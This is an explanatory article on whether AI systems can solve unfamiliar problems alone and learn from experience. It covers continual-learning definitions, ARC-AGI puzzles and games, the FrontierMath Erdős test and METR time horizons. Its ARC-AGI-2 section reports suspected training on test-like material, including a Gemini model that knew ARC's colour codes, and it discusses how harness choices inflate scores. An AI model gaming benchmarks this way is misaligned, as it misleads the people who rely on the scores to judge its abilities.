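# Can AI Systems Solve Problems Independently and Keep Learning from Experience?

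## What counts as solving a problem alone and learning from it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Products that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer, sometimes with very little supervision. People who do such jobs run into problems nobody prepared them for, solve them, and do better when something similar comes up again. Whether AI systems do this too is harder to tell than one might expect, because solving a problem, managing without help and learning from the result are separate achievements, and the way developers build AI systems makes them more likely than people to achieve one without the others.

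### From training to a working system

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Developers run examples through the network, measure how far its output is from the target, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. This process, called training, gives the model skills that nobody programmed by hand.

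The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages. In pre-training, developers train the network on a vast and varied collection of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it further on selected examples or rewarding it for outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for attempts that pass an automatic check. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why developers do not start over whenever a user finds a mistake.

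A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. When a chatbot brings up something from last month's conversation, the surrounding software has kept a record in a separate database and supplied it again as input.

Such records reach the model through the context window, the text and other input that it can take into account at one time. Instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions all share this limited space. In *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns developers that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it works with) grows, so problems start before the space runs out.

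A model by itself only turns input into output. To let it search a database or edit a file, developers put it inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, builds its context and stores its notes. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the layer that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and decides when to stop, and calls the instructions and tools themselves the "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. It also points out that a test of an "agent", a model that acts through tools, tests the model and the harness together. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

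When a long job outgrows the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to store an agent's experience, describes this step as irreversible and often lossy. The agent loses any detail the summary omits unless the harness has kept a copy elsewhere.

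### One employee, three different months

Suppose a new employee in an import firm's accounts office receives an invoice from a supplier that has just merged with a competitor. The invoice has two tax numbers and a discount that the office manual doesn't cover. She works out the correct entry, but only after a colleague tells her which contract to look up and checks her figures. When a nearly identical invoice arrives three weeks later, she has to start from scratch. She can solve an unfamiliar problem with help, but she cannot yet do it alone and has not learned from the experience.

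Suppose instead that she processes three hundred ordinary invoices without help, all covered by the manual, and is just as fast and accurate on the last day of the month as on the first. She has worked alone, but she hasn't faced an unfamiliar problem or learned anything. Or suppose she gets every odd invoice wrong, a colleague walks her through each correction, and with that colleague still beside her she makes fewer errors on each later invoice of the same kind. She is now learning, although she has never solved a new kind of case or worked alone.

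People who solve a problem on their own usually learn from it. Someone who struggles through a strange invoice, for example, almost always remembers something about it. In software, solving problems and retaining what was learned have to be engineered separately. A model with fixed weights and no stored notes starts every session in the same state. Even if it solves a problem by itself that nobody else in an office could, it will retain nothing from that work in the next session.

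All three abilities come in degrees. Whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on what the solver has seen before, which for a model means training data that outsiders can seldom inspect. How independently a system works depends on who sets the goal, supplies the method and checks the result. Feedback also counts as help. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each a sequence of five assignments. In one of its two settings, a system whose submission fails is told which category of requirement it did not meet and gets one more attempt. A system that passes on the second attempt has corrected its work, but with more help than one that spotted the fault unprompted.

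*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates three increasingly demanding cases in which an agent could be better prepared next time: the same episode or a near-duplicate, an unseen variant from the same family of tasks, and a distinct task that shares some underlying structure. For the employee, these might be the merged supplier's next invoice, an invoice from another merged supplier, and a customs form that depends on the same tax rule. She may be able to handle the near-duplicate by looking up an old answer, but the customs form requires her to have extracted the rule.

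### Where experience can leave a mark

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Experiments in 1989 showed that a network trained on one task after another could lose what it had learned earlier, because the new training overwrote the weights the old skill depended on. This sharp loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and for a long time researchers mostly used "continual learning" to mean preventing it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that this definition is incomplete because a system also has to become more competent as the world changes. The two goals are compatible, but a system could meet the first without learning anything new.

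The *Continual Learning Exam* paper brings both together in one general rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and s for whatever the system retains outside them, such as notes, saved procedures and the current context. Experience, e, means what the system did, the results, and any feedback, reward or training examples. The update procedure, U, computes new weights and a new stored state from the old ones and the new experience. The subscript n counts updates, and one assignment may contain several.

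Suppose a system sends a date to an accounting program in the wrong format, receives an error message, and succeeds on the second try. The record of both attempts is e. If the harness saves a line such as "this program puts the day before the month", s changes. If a developer trains the model on the record, θ changes. If neither happens, the next session starts with the old θ and the old s, and the same mistake is as likely as before. For a system with fixed weights, the rule becomes Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so all learning has to happen through changes to the stored state.

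The rule puts the context window and long-term notes under the same letter, although they differ in practice. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes them by what survives the end of a session. Information in the context is lost, while an external store and changes to the weights remain.

| Where experience goes | What changes | How long the effect lasts | What can go wrong |
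|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | s, within the session | Until the session ends or compaction drops the detail | Space is limited and recall worsens as the context grows |
| Notes and other stored records | s, across sessions | Until something deletes or overwrites the record | The harness fails to retrieve a note, or the model misapplies it |
| Weights | θ | Until later training overwrites it | Updates are costly, hard to inspect or undo, and can cause catastrophic forgetting |

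In-context learning is improvement within the context window, with no change to the weights θ. Systems can also store information across sessions without changing θ, and they do this in different ways. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which related tasks follow one another, includes a system with a notepad that the model revises at every turn, judging for itself what is worth keeping. It also includes Mem0, software that takes over most of that judgement by extracting memories automatically and fetching the ten most relevant ones for each new step.

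The rule also excludes some apparent cases of learning. Many recent models produce long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this extra computation can help them solve problems they would otherwise fail. Under the account in *Continual Learning Exam*, a system that retains nothing from this effort has solved the problem without learning, because θ and s are the same afterwards as before. A company's next model also doesn't show that the previous one was learning while in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new releases and one-off retraining at a user's request out of their main definition, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to the system's own experience.

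A system has learned if it does better later because of what happened earlier, which can be observed. A good saved note can produce that improvement, and changing the weights doesn't guarantee it. Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to the weights, and likens a chatbot with a database to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. The comparison is a fair warning about how clumsy notes can be, but the definition is too strict because it excludes notes without checking whether they help the system improve.

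### Who decides what to learn

U involves deciding which experiences to keep, when to update and how to reuse the result. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks systems in five tiers by how much of this they do themselves. At T1, these decisions all follow predefined rules. A T2 system makes them as it works towards goals that people set within a given family of tasks, and it checks and revises what it has learned. A T3 system does the same in unfamiliar domains, without a new human-designed procedure for each. A T4 system is given a research problem and designs the investigation itself, including how to check its findings, and then reuses those findings. A T5 system also chooses its research problems.

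The paper places current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex at T1, with T2 emerging, because they follow predefined memory routines but have some choice over what to retain. This placement is based on how the products work, not on a test score. Each tier also requires everything in the tiers below it, so a system that designed excellent experiments but relied on a rigid memory routine would remain at T1. The scale measures autonomy in learning rather than problem-solving ability.

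### Why scores and learning come apart

Most tests of AI systems present problems one at a time and count the correct answers. A high count shows that the system could solve those problems, but not whether experience during use helped, because its weights may already have contained everything it needed at release.

A rising score over a long series of tasks is not enough to show learning either, because the later tasks may simply be easier. To reduce such effects, *Continual Learning Bench* averages five runs per task, possibly with the items in different orders. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends the decisive test, which compares a system that has kept its experience with a copy whose stored state has been reset. The gain is the difference between their scores on the same task. Both must have the same model, tools and computing budget, because otherwise the effects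 of extra text in the context or extra computation could be mistaken for learning.

A system's score and its gain from experience are separate measures, and neither can replace the other. For example, one hypothetical system might score 80% both with and without its past experience, while another scores 20% without it and 35% with it. Only the second system learned, gaining 15 points, but an employer who needed the work done tomorrow would still choose the first. Gains are also limited by the starting score, since a system that begins at 95% cannot gain more than five points however well it learns.

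In the *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Opus 5 passed the most assignments, but Claude Sonnet 5 improved more than twice as much with feedback and a second attempt. This improvement is not a gain in the strict sense, because it combines the effect of feedback with the effect of trying again. According to the paper, isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require a separate comparison, with the harness reset before each task.

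A gain can also fade. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes measuring retention by dividing the gain that remains after a delay and some intervening work by the gain immediately after the experience. If a system was 20 points better at first and is 5 points better after a hundred other tasks, it has kept a quarter of the gain. If it was no better at first, it had nothing to retain, and the failure was in learning rather than memory.

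Forward transfer measures whether earlier work prepares a system for a new task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trains a system on a sequence of tasks and, just before it trains on the next one, compares its accuracy on that task with the original model's. Forward transfer is the average of these differences. It comes closest to the everyday idea of an employee whose first month has made her better prepared for the second, but it can occur only when the tasks have something in common to discover. *Continual Learning Bench* therefore builds a hidden structure into each series of tasks, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's habits in a game, which a system can work out only by carrying information from one task to the next.

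Researchers disagree on whether current systems' lack of certain abilities is a fundamental barrier. Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called the absence of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who suspects the problem is less difficult than it seems. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether a combination of notes, retrieval and further training of the weights would be enough, or whether something more basic in the models' design would have to change.

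## Solving problems unlike the training data

Outsiders can seldom check whether a given problem was in a model's training data. To test a system on unfamiliar problems, researchers therefore invent new ones or use old ones that nobody has solved. The best models improved quickly on both during 2026, but it is harder to say why.

### Intelligence as efficiency

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* against judging machines by their skill at particular tasks. With enough training, developers can make a system highly skilled at any one task, as superhuman Go programs had shown. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If two people play chess equally well, but one has played a hundred games and the other ten thousand, the definition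 favours the first.

A test of this ability has to limit how much the test-taker can gain from prior knowledge. Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule from them. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that things hold together as objects. The Foundation (ARC Prize for short), which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and yearly competitions.

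In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first "before" grid might have one red cell and a row of three blue cells on a black background. In the "after" grid, the row has turned green and the red cell hasn't changed. The rule could be that blue objects turn green, that rows do, or that the largest object does. In the second pair, a yellow block of four cells turns green, while a single blue cell and a row of three red cells stay the same, which rules out both colour and row shape. In the third pair, a seven-cell blue zigzag turns green and a four-cell block does not, which again fits the rule that the largest object turns green. The test grid has five objects in new shapes and colours, and the solver must turn the largest one green and leave everything else unchanged.

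Solving these puzzles takes no schooling, and remembering one answer doesn't help with the next puzzle, because its rule is different. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Computers did poorly on the set for five years. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by a brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models trained only to predict text did badly however large they became, and still did in March 2026. Scores rose in 2024, when competitors began adjusting a network's weights on the examples in each puzzle, and when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built models that reason at length before they answer.

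ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for pure language models and single digits for reasoning systems, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The winner of that year's competition reached 24%, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The Foundation attributes only part of this rise to better reasoning. A developer can have a model generate ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The official test puzzles stay secret, but the model has practised on so many similar ones that it has little left to work out. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, whether on purpose or by accident. As evidence, it cites a check of Google's Gemini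 3 Deep Think, in which the model's written reasoning matched green with 3 and magenta with 6. ARC's files use the same codes, but the Foundation's prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the test. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material, but this does not show how much that raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and nothing moves until the player acts. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo action and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The official prompt gives a model only the goal of winning the game and instructions for submitting moves.

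A game might open with a white square, an orange square and a wall with a gap in it. The player presses a key and the white square moves left. After a few more presses it bumps into the orange square, which moves too, so the white square can push things. An outline beyond the wall is the same size as the orange square, which suggests a goal. The player pushes the orange square through the gap and onto the outline, and the level ends. The next level has two outlines and a wall that closes after ten moves. To get this far, the player has had to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it, the four abilities the Foundation set out to test.

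Its designers kept out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that cultural knowledge would not help. They also tried to make each game different, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. A player can occasionally win the first level by luck, but later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, and random play should almost never get through them.

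Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means that the Foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for its competition. Official scores for commercial models come from the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Most independent researchers can use only the public set. *Schema* (2026), for instance, uses the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total, to test an agent that writes programs to model unknown environments. Results on the public games may not carry over to the others. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in the 2026 competition found that checks on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

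The human comparison comes from 486 members of the public, whom the Foundation paid to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

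### How the score works

The scoring follows from Chollet's definition, since a player who learns quickly needs fewer moves. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and picks the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five. Call that number h, and the AI's number of actions on the same level a. The score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

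An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The Foundation stops a run once it has used five times the human number, so the least an AI can earn for a completed level is 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from swamping the rest. (As printed, the formula lets a level earn up to 132%, because it squares the capped figure, while the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.)

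Later levels count for more. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k, the score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

Levels that the AI doesn't complete score zero. The first term in the brackets is a cap, so an AI cannot make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average of E over all the games.

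Suppose an AI completes three levels of a five-level game. It matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3 but takes twice as many actions on level 2. Its weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 = 4.5, and the weights add up to 15, so it scores 30%. If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have reached the cap of 6/15, or 40%.

Only moves in the game count as actions. An AI may reason for an hour before pressing a key, or run calculations behind the scenes, without lowering its score. The measure therefore reflects how much experience of a game a system needs, not how much computation it uses. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation had expected this measure to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

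### From half a per cent to nearly everything

If each game had six levels, an AI that finished only the easy first level of every game at the human pace would score about 5%. The best of the leading models at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September the results were very different.

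| Model | Date | Score on semi-private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's own |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | ARC Prize's own |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | ARC Prize's own |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | ARC Prize's own ("Standard") |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | With OpenAI's context management ("Provider Adapter") |

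Claude Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the model translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, then doubled Opus 5's score.

The two figures for Astra differ because of what the model could remember between moves. Bigio and Sanders had looked into this in July because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled them. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves with brief notes, but it had to work out its plan again before each move.

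Bigio and Sanders changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction to summarise the history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize has since confirmed the effect on games that OpenAI could not see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, Astra scores between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort allowed. With its reasoning kept and its history compacted, it scores between 96.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores higher in OpenAI's set-up with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

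Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing companies' systems. Newspapers that put its 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% were comparing different tests, as TNW admits it did. The 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the 62.7% comes from a set-up in which only the machine forgets its plans, which would make that comparison misleading.

ARC Prize partly disagrees. It expects a truly general system to manage under the Standard conditions too, and it now reports both figures. According to The Decoder, Chollet's own rule is that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the test.

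With its memory intact, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need far more exploration than a person, but found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra's 99.9% run was much more expensive than human testing, however. It cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize does not claim that a model that masters them has general intelligence.

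### Problems that nobody had solved

Every ARC game was designed so that an ordinary person could finish it in about 20 minutes. Unsolved mathematics is unfamiliar in a different way, because no solution exists for a model to have memorised. In August 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI built a test from unsolved questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it announced the test with the first results on 1 September. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August. He looked for problems that would merit a paper in a leading journal if a human solved them.

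A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human guidance, and can use only mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. Of the five models Epoch AI ran, Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

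Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets or a different set-up. Counting all of them, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems produced nothing.

One of the five is the oldest question in Bloom's catalogue, which Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had since found sets that brought N down to about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved him wrong by showing that, for any fraction, however small, suitable sets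 exist with N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The solution doesn't count towards the official score because it cost $405.

Lean probably makes the models look weaker than they are. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture earlier in the year with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find the right argument but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

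By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, warn that a list of announced successes gives no success rate unless one also knows about the failures, the cost and any human help. The official run produced only two solutions, but it is more informative because Epoch AI fixed the problems and the budget in advance.

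### Did the harness do it?

A better harness can raise a score, but harnesses don't explain the whole rise, because new models also do better than old ones under the same conditions. Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's provider-neutral conditions, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In the Erdős test, all five models used the same harness.

Two wins against none is a small difference, but it is unlikely to be luck because Astra solved both problems repeatedly. It solved one of its two official problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed.

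How much credit a model deserves also depends on what its harness contributes. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public ARC games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that the Foundation built with as much human insight as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness adapted for the test, scored 5.2%. In the successful cases, people had done much of the discovery beforehand. OpenAI's context management gives the model back its own earlier thinking and contains no such hints about the games, so most of the credit for the 99.9% score belongs to Astra.

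Harness improvements don't help on every task. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models helper agents and the library of papers, although neither had improved accuracy in an earlier test on open conjectures. Forgetting hurts performance much more in a game that takes hundreds of moves.

### Did the models just search more?

A system can solve an unfamiliar problem by trying many things, without understanding much. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition for ARC-AGI-3 was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and explored from there. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. If Astra worked this way, it would use far more actions than people do, which would lower its score. Its low action counts rule out blind trial and error inside the games.

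They don't rule out search that the model runs without taking actions in the game. When ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness that let it run code, the model wrote its own planning and search programs. For a maze game with guards, it built a route-finder, added the rules of combat, modelled the moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on screen. This kind of search works only if the model has inferred the rules correctly, and Astra had to infer them from a limited number of moves. So search may explain how Astra found good plans, but it doesn't explain how Astra learned the rules.

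Search plays a larger part in mathematics. Astra needed more than $300 of computing for three of its five solutions, and it failed at least once on each of those three problems. Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. But the other models had the same official budget and found no solutions, so spending alone cannot explain Astra's lead.

### Did developers train for the test?

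The computer scientist Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that text from the public web made language models far more general than earlier AI, but that developers have used up nearly all of it. To improve a model further, they collect and clean data for one specialist subject after another, or build simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. People generalise much more widely after far less reading and practice. Ng still expects rapid progress, because this piecemeal work adds up and models do generalise to a limited extent.

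If he is right, scores should be high where developers have arranged practice and drop sharply elsewhere. The ARC results partly fit this prediction. At the same reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 30.16% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap must come from the harness and the strict scoring, but a general puzzle-solving ability should have carried over better to the games.

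Astra's result is harder to interpret. Developers can see the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and a company could generate thousands of imitations for its models to practise on. The hidden games differ from the public ones, so such practice would help less, but it would still have some value. Either targeted training or a real improvement in reasoning could explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months of the test's release. OpenAI points to a success outside the test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is a single example, though, and the game is not very unfamiliar because it is a sequel to a well-known one.

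Nobody could have trained Astra on solutions to the Erdős problems, because none existed, but it could have practiced on similar work. Lean proofs are ideal for RLVR because a computer can check them automatically. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and receive exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions. Developers could also use ARC-like games for RLVR, since these give a clear signal when a player wins. Success on these two tests is therefore weak evidence of ability in fields where no automatic check exists, such as negotiating a contract or managing a team.

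A controlled experiment could separate the effect of practice from that of broader reasoning. A developer would give two copies of one model the same amount of RLVR, but include ARC-like games in the training of only one. Both copies would then play games of an entirely different design in the same harness. If the copy that had never practised on games improved almost as much as the other over the original model, the training would have strengthened something general. If only the copy trained on games improved, and only on games resembling its practice, the result would support Ng's account. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol cannot separate the two effects, because the models differ in many ways and outsiders don't know how either was made.

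### The case for broader reasoning

A model that reasons better in general should improve on tests that have little in common, and Astra did. It set the record on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to move coloured blocks around a screen, and in the official run it was the only model to solve any of the Erdős problems, which required proving theorems about graphs. Separate training on games and on proofs could also produce these results, but it would not so easily explain how Astra worked. In the ARC games, it made up a compact notation for each set of rules, recording where objects were and which moves had to follow in what order. In mathematics, Adamczewski and Bloom found on a first inspection that its six solutions to one problem contained three distinct arguments, as did its four solutions to another. Such variety would be unlikely if Astra were repeating a memorised method.

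Adamczewski and Bloom expect experts to need time to judge how original those arguments are. A small change to a known technique that everyone had missed is sometimes enough to solve even a famous open problem. A new combination of old methods is still a solution to an unfamiliar problem, and human mathematicians publish many papers of that kind. However, it is weaker evidence that the model could cope in a field where the useful methods are not already in its training data.

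On balance, the evidence suggests that reasoning has really improved, though unevenly. Targeted practice probably enlarged the improvement, and a poor harness partly hid it. Ng's argument allows for some generalisation, so the disagreement is about how much. Neither test requires a system to come up with its own problem. An ARC player has to discover the goal, but the designers set it, and the Erdős problems are fully stated in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

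## Working without human help

Most work is less clearly specified than the Erdős problems. Someone has to choose the problem, plan an approach, carry it out, notice mistakes, and judge when the result is good enough to hand over.

Suppose an analyst at a supermarket chain notices that milk sales have dropped in some shops. She decides it is worth investigating, plans to compare shops that moved their fridges with shops that didn't, and writes the code. The difference looks suspiciously large, and she finds that two of the shops had closed for a week. She corrects for that and stops when further checks no longer change the answer. An AI agent might write the code in a minute but still depend on her for all the other steps.

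OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. They told the company that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, while some in pre-training had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers also think they are better than the agents at picking promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, although one doubted that this advantage would last. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that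 need substantial correction. Researchers may overrate their own contribution, but OpenAI sells these agents and has little reason to understate what they can do.

### Measuring work in human hours

Agents have made the most progress in carrying out work that someone else has defined. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures this by how long the same work takes a skilled person, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

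METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

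P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, P is the agent's chance of success, and h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The chance is 80% when (t/h)ᵇ equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). A smaller b makes the curve flatter and the two horizons further apart.

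A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long an agent can work. METR warns against the second reading because agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* nevertheless describes METR's result for the model Claude Mythos Preview as the number of hours that it "could work". METR's testers also start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

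METR's staff have also done part of the job in advance by giving every task clear instructions and an automatic test of success. The agent still has to plan, do the work and recover from its own mistakes, but it doesn't have to find a problem worth solving.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by h:

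P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t/h = log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32. An agent with a constant failure rate would therefore have an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon.

In December 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older version of its task suite. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its 50% horizon. It appears more reliable than predicted on long tasks. At four times the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would leave a 6% chance of success, while METR's curve gives about 31%, though few tasks in the suite were long enough to test that.

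If failures depend on the particular task, and not only on its length, that would explain the flat curve. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It made six attempts at each task that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six would have come out the same on only one task in 32.

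For someone who wants to delegate work, this pattern is worse than random failure. Running an agent again helps if it failed by chance, but not if it lacks something the task requires. Unless the person can tell in advance which tasks are beyond the agent, someone has to check every result. A 99% horizon would be closer to what many employers need, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

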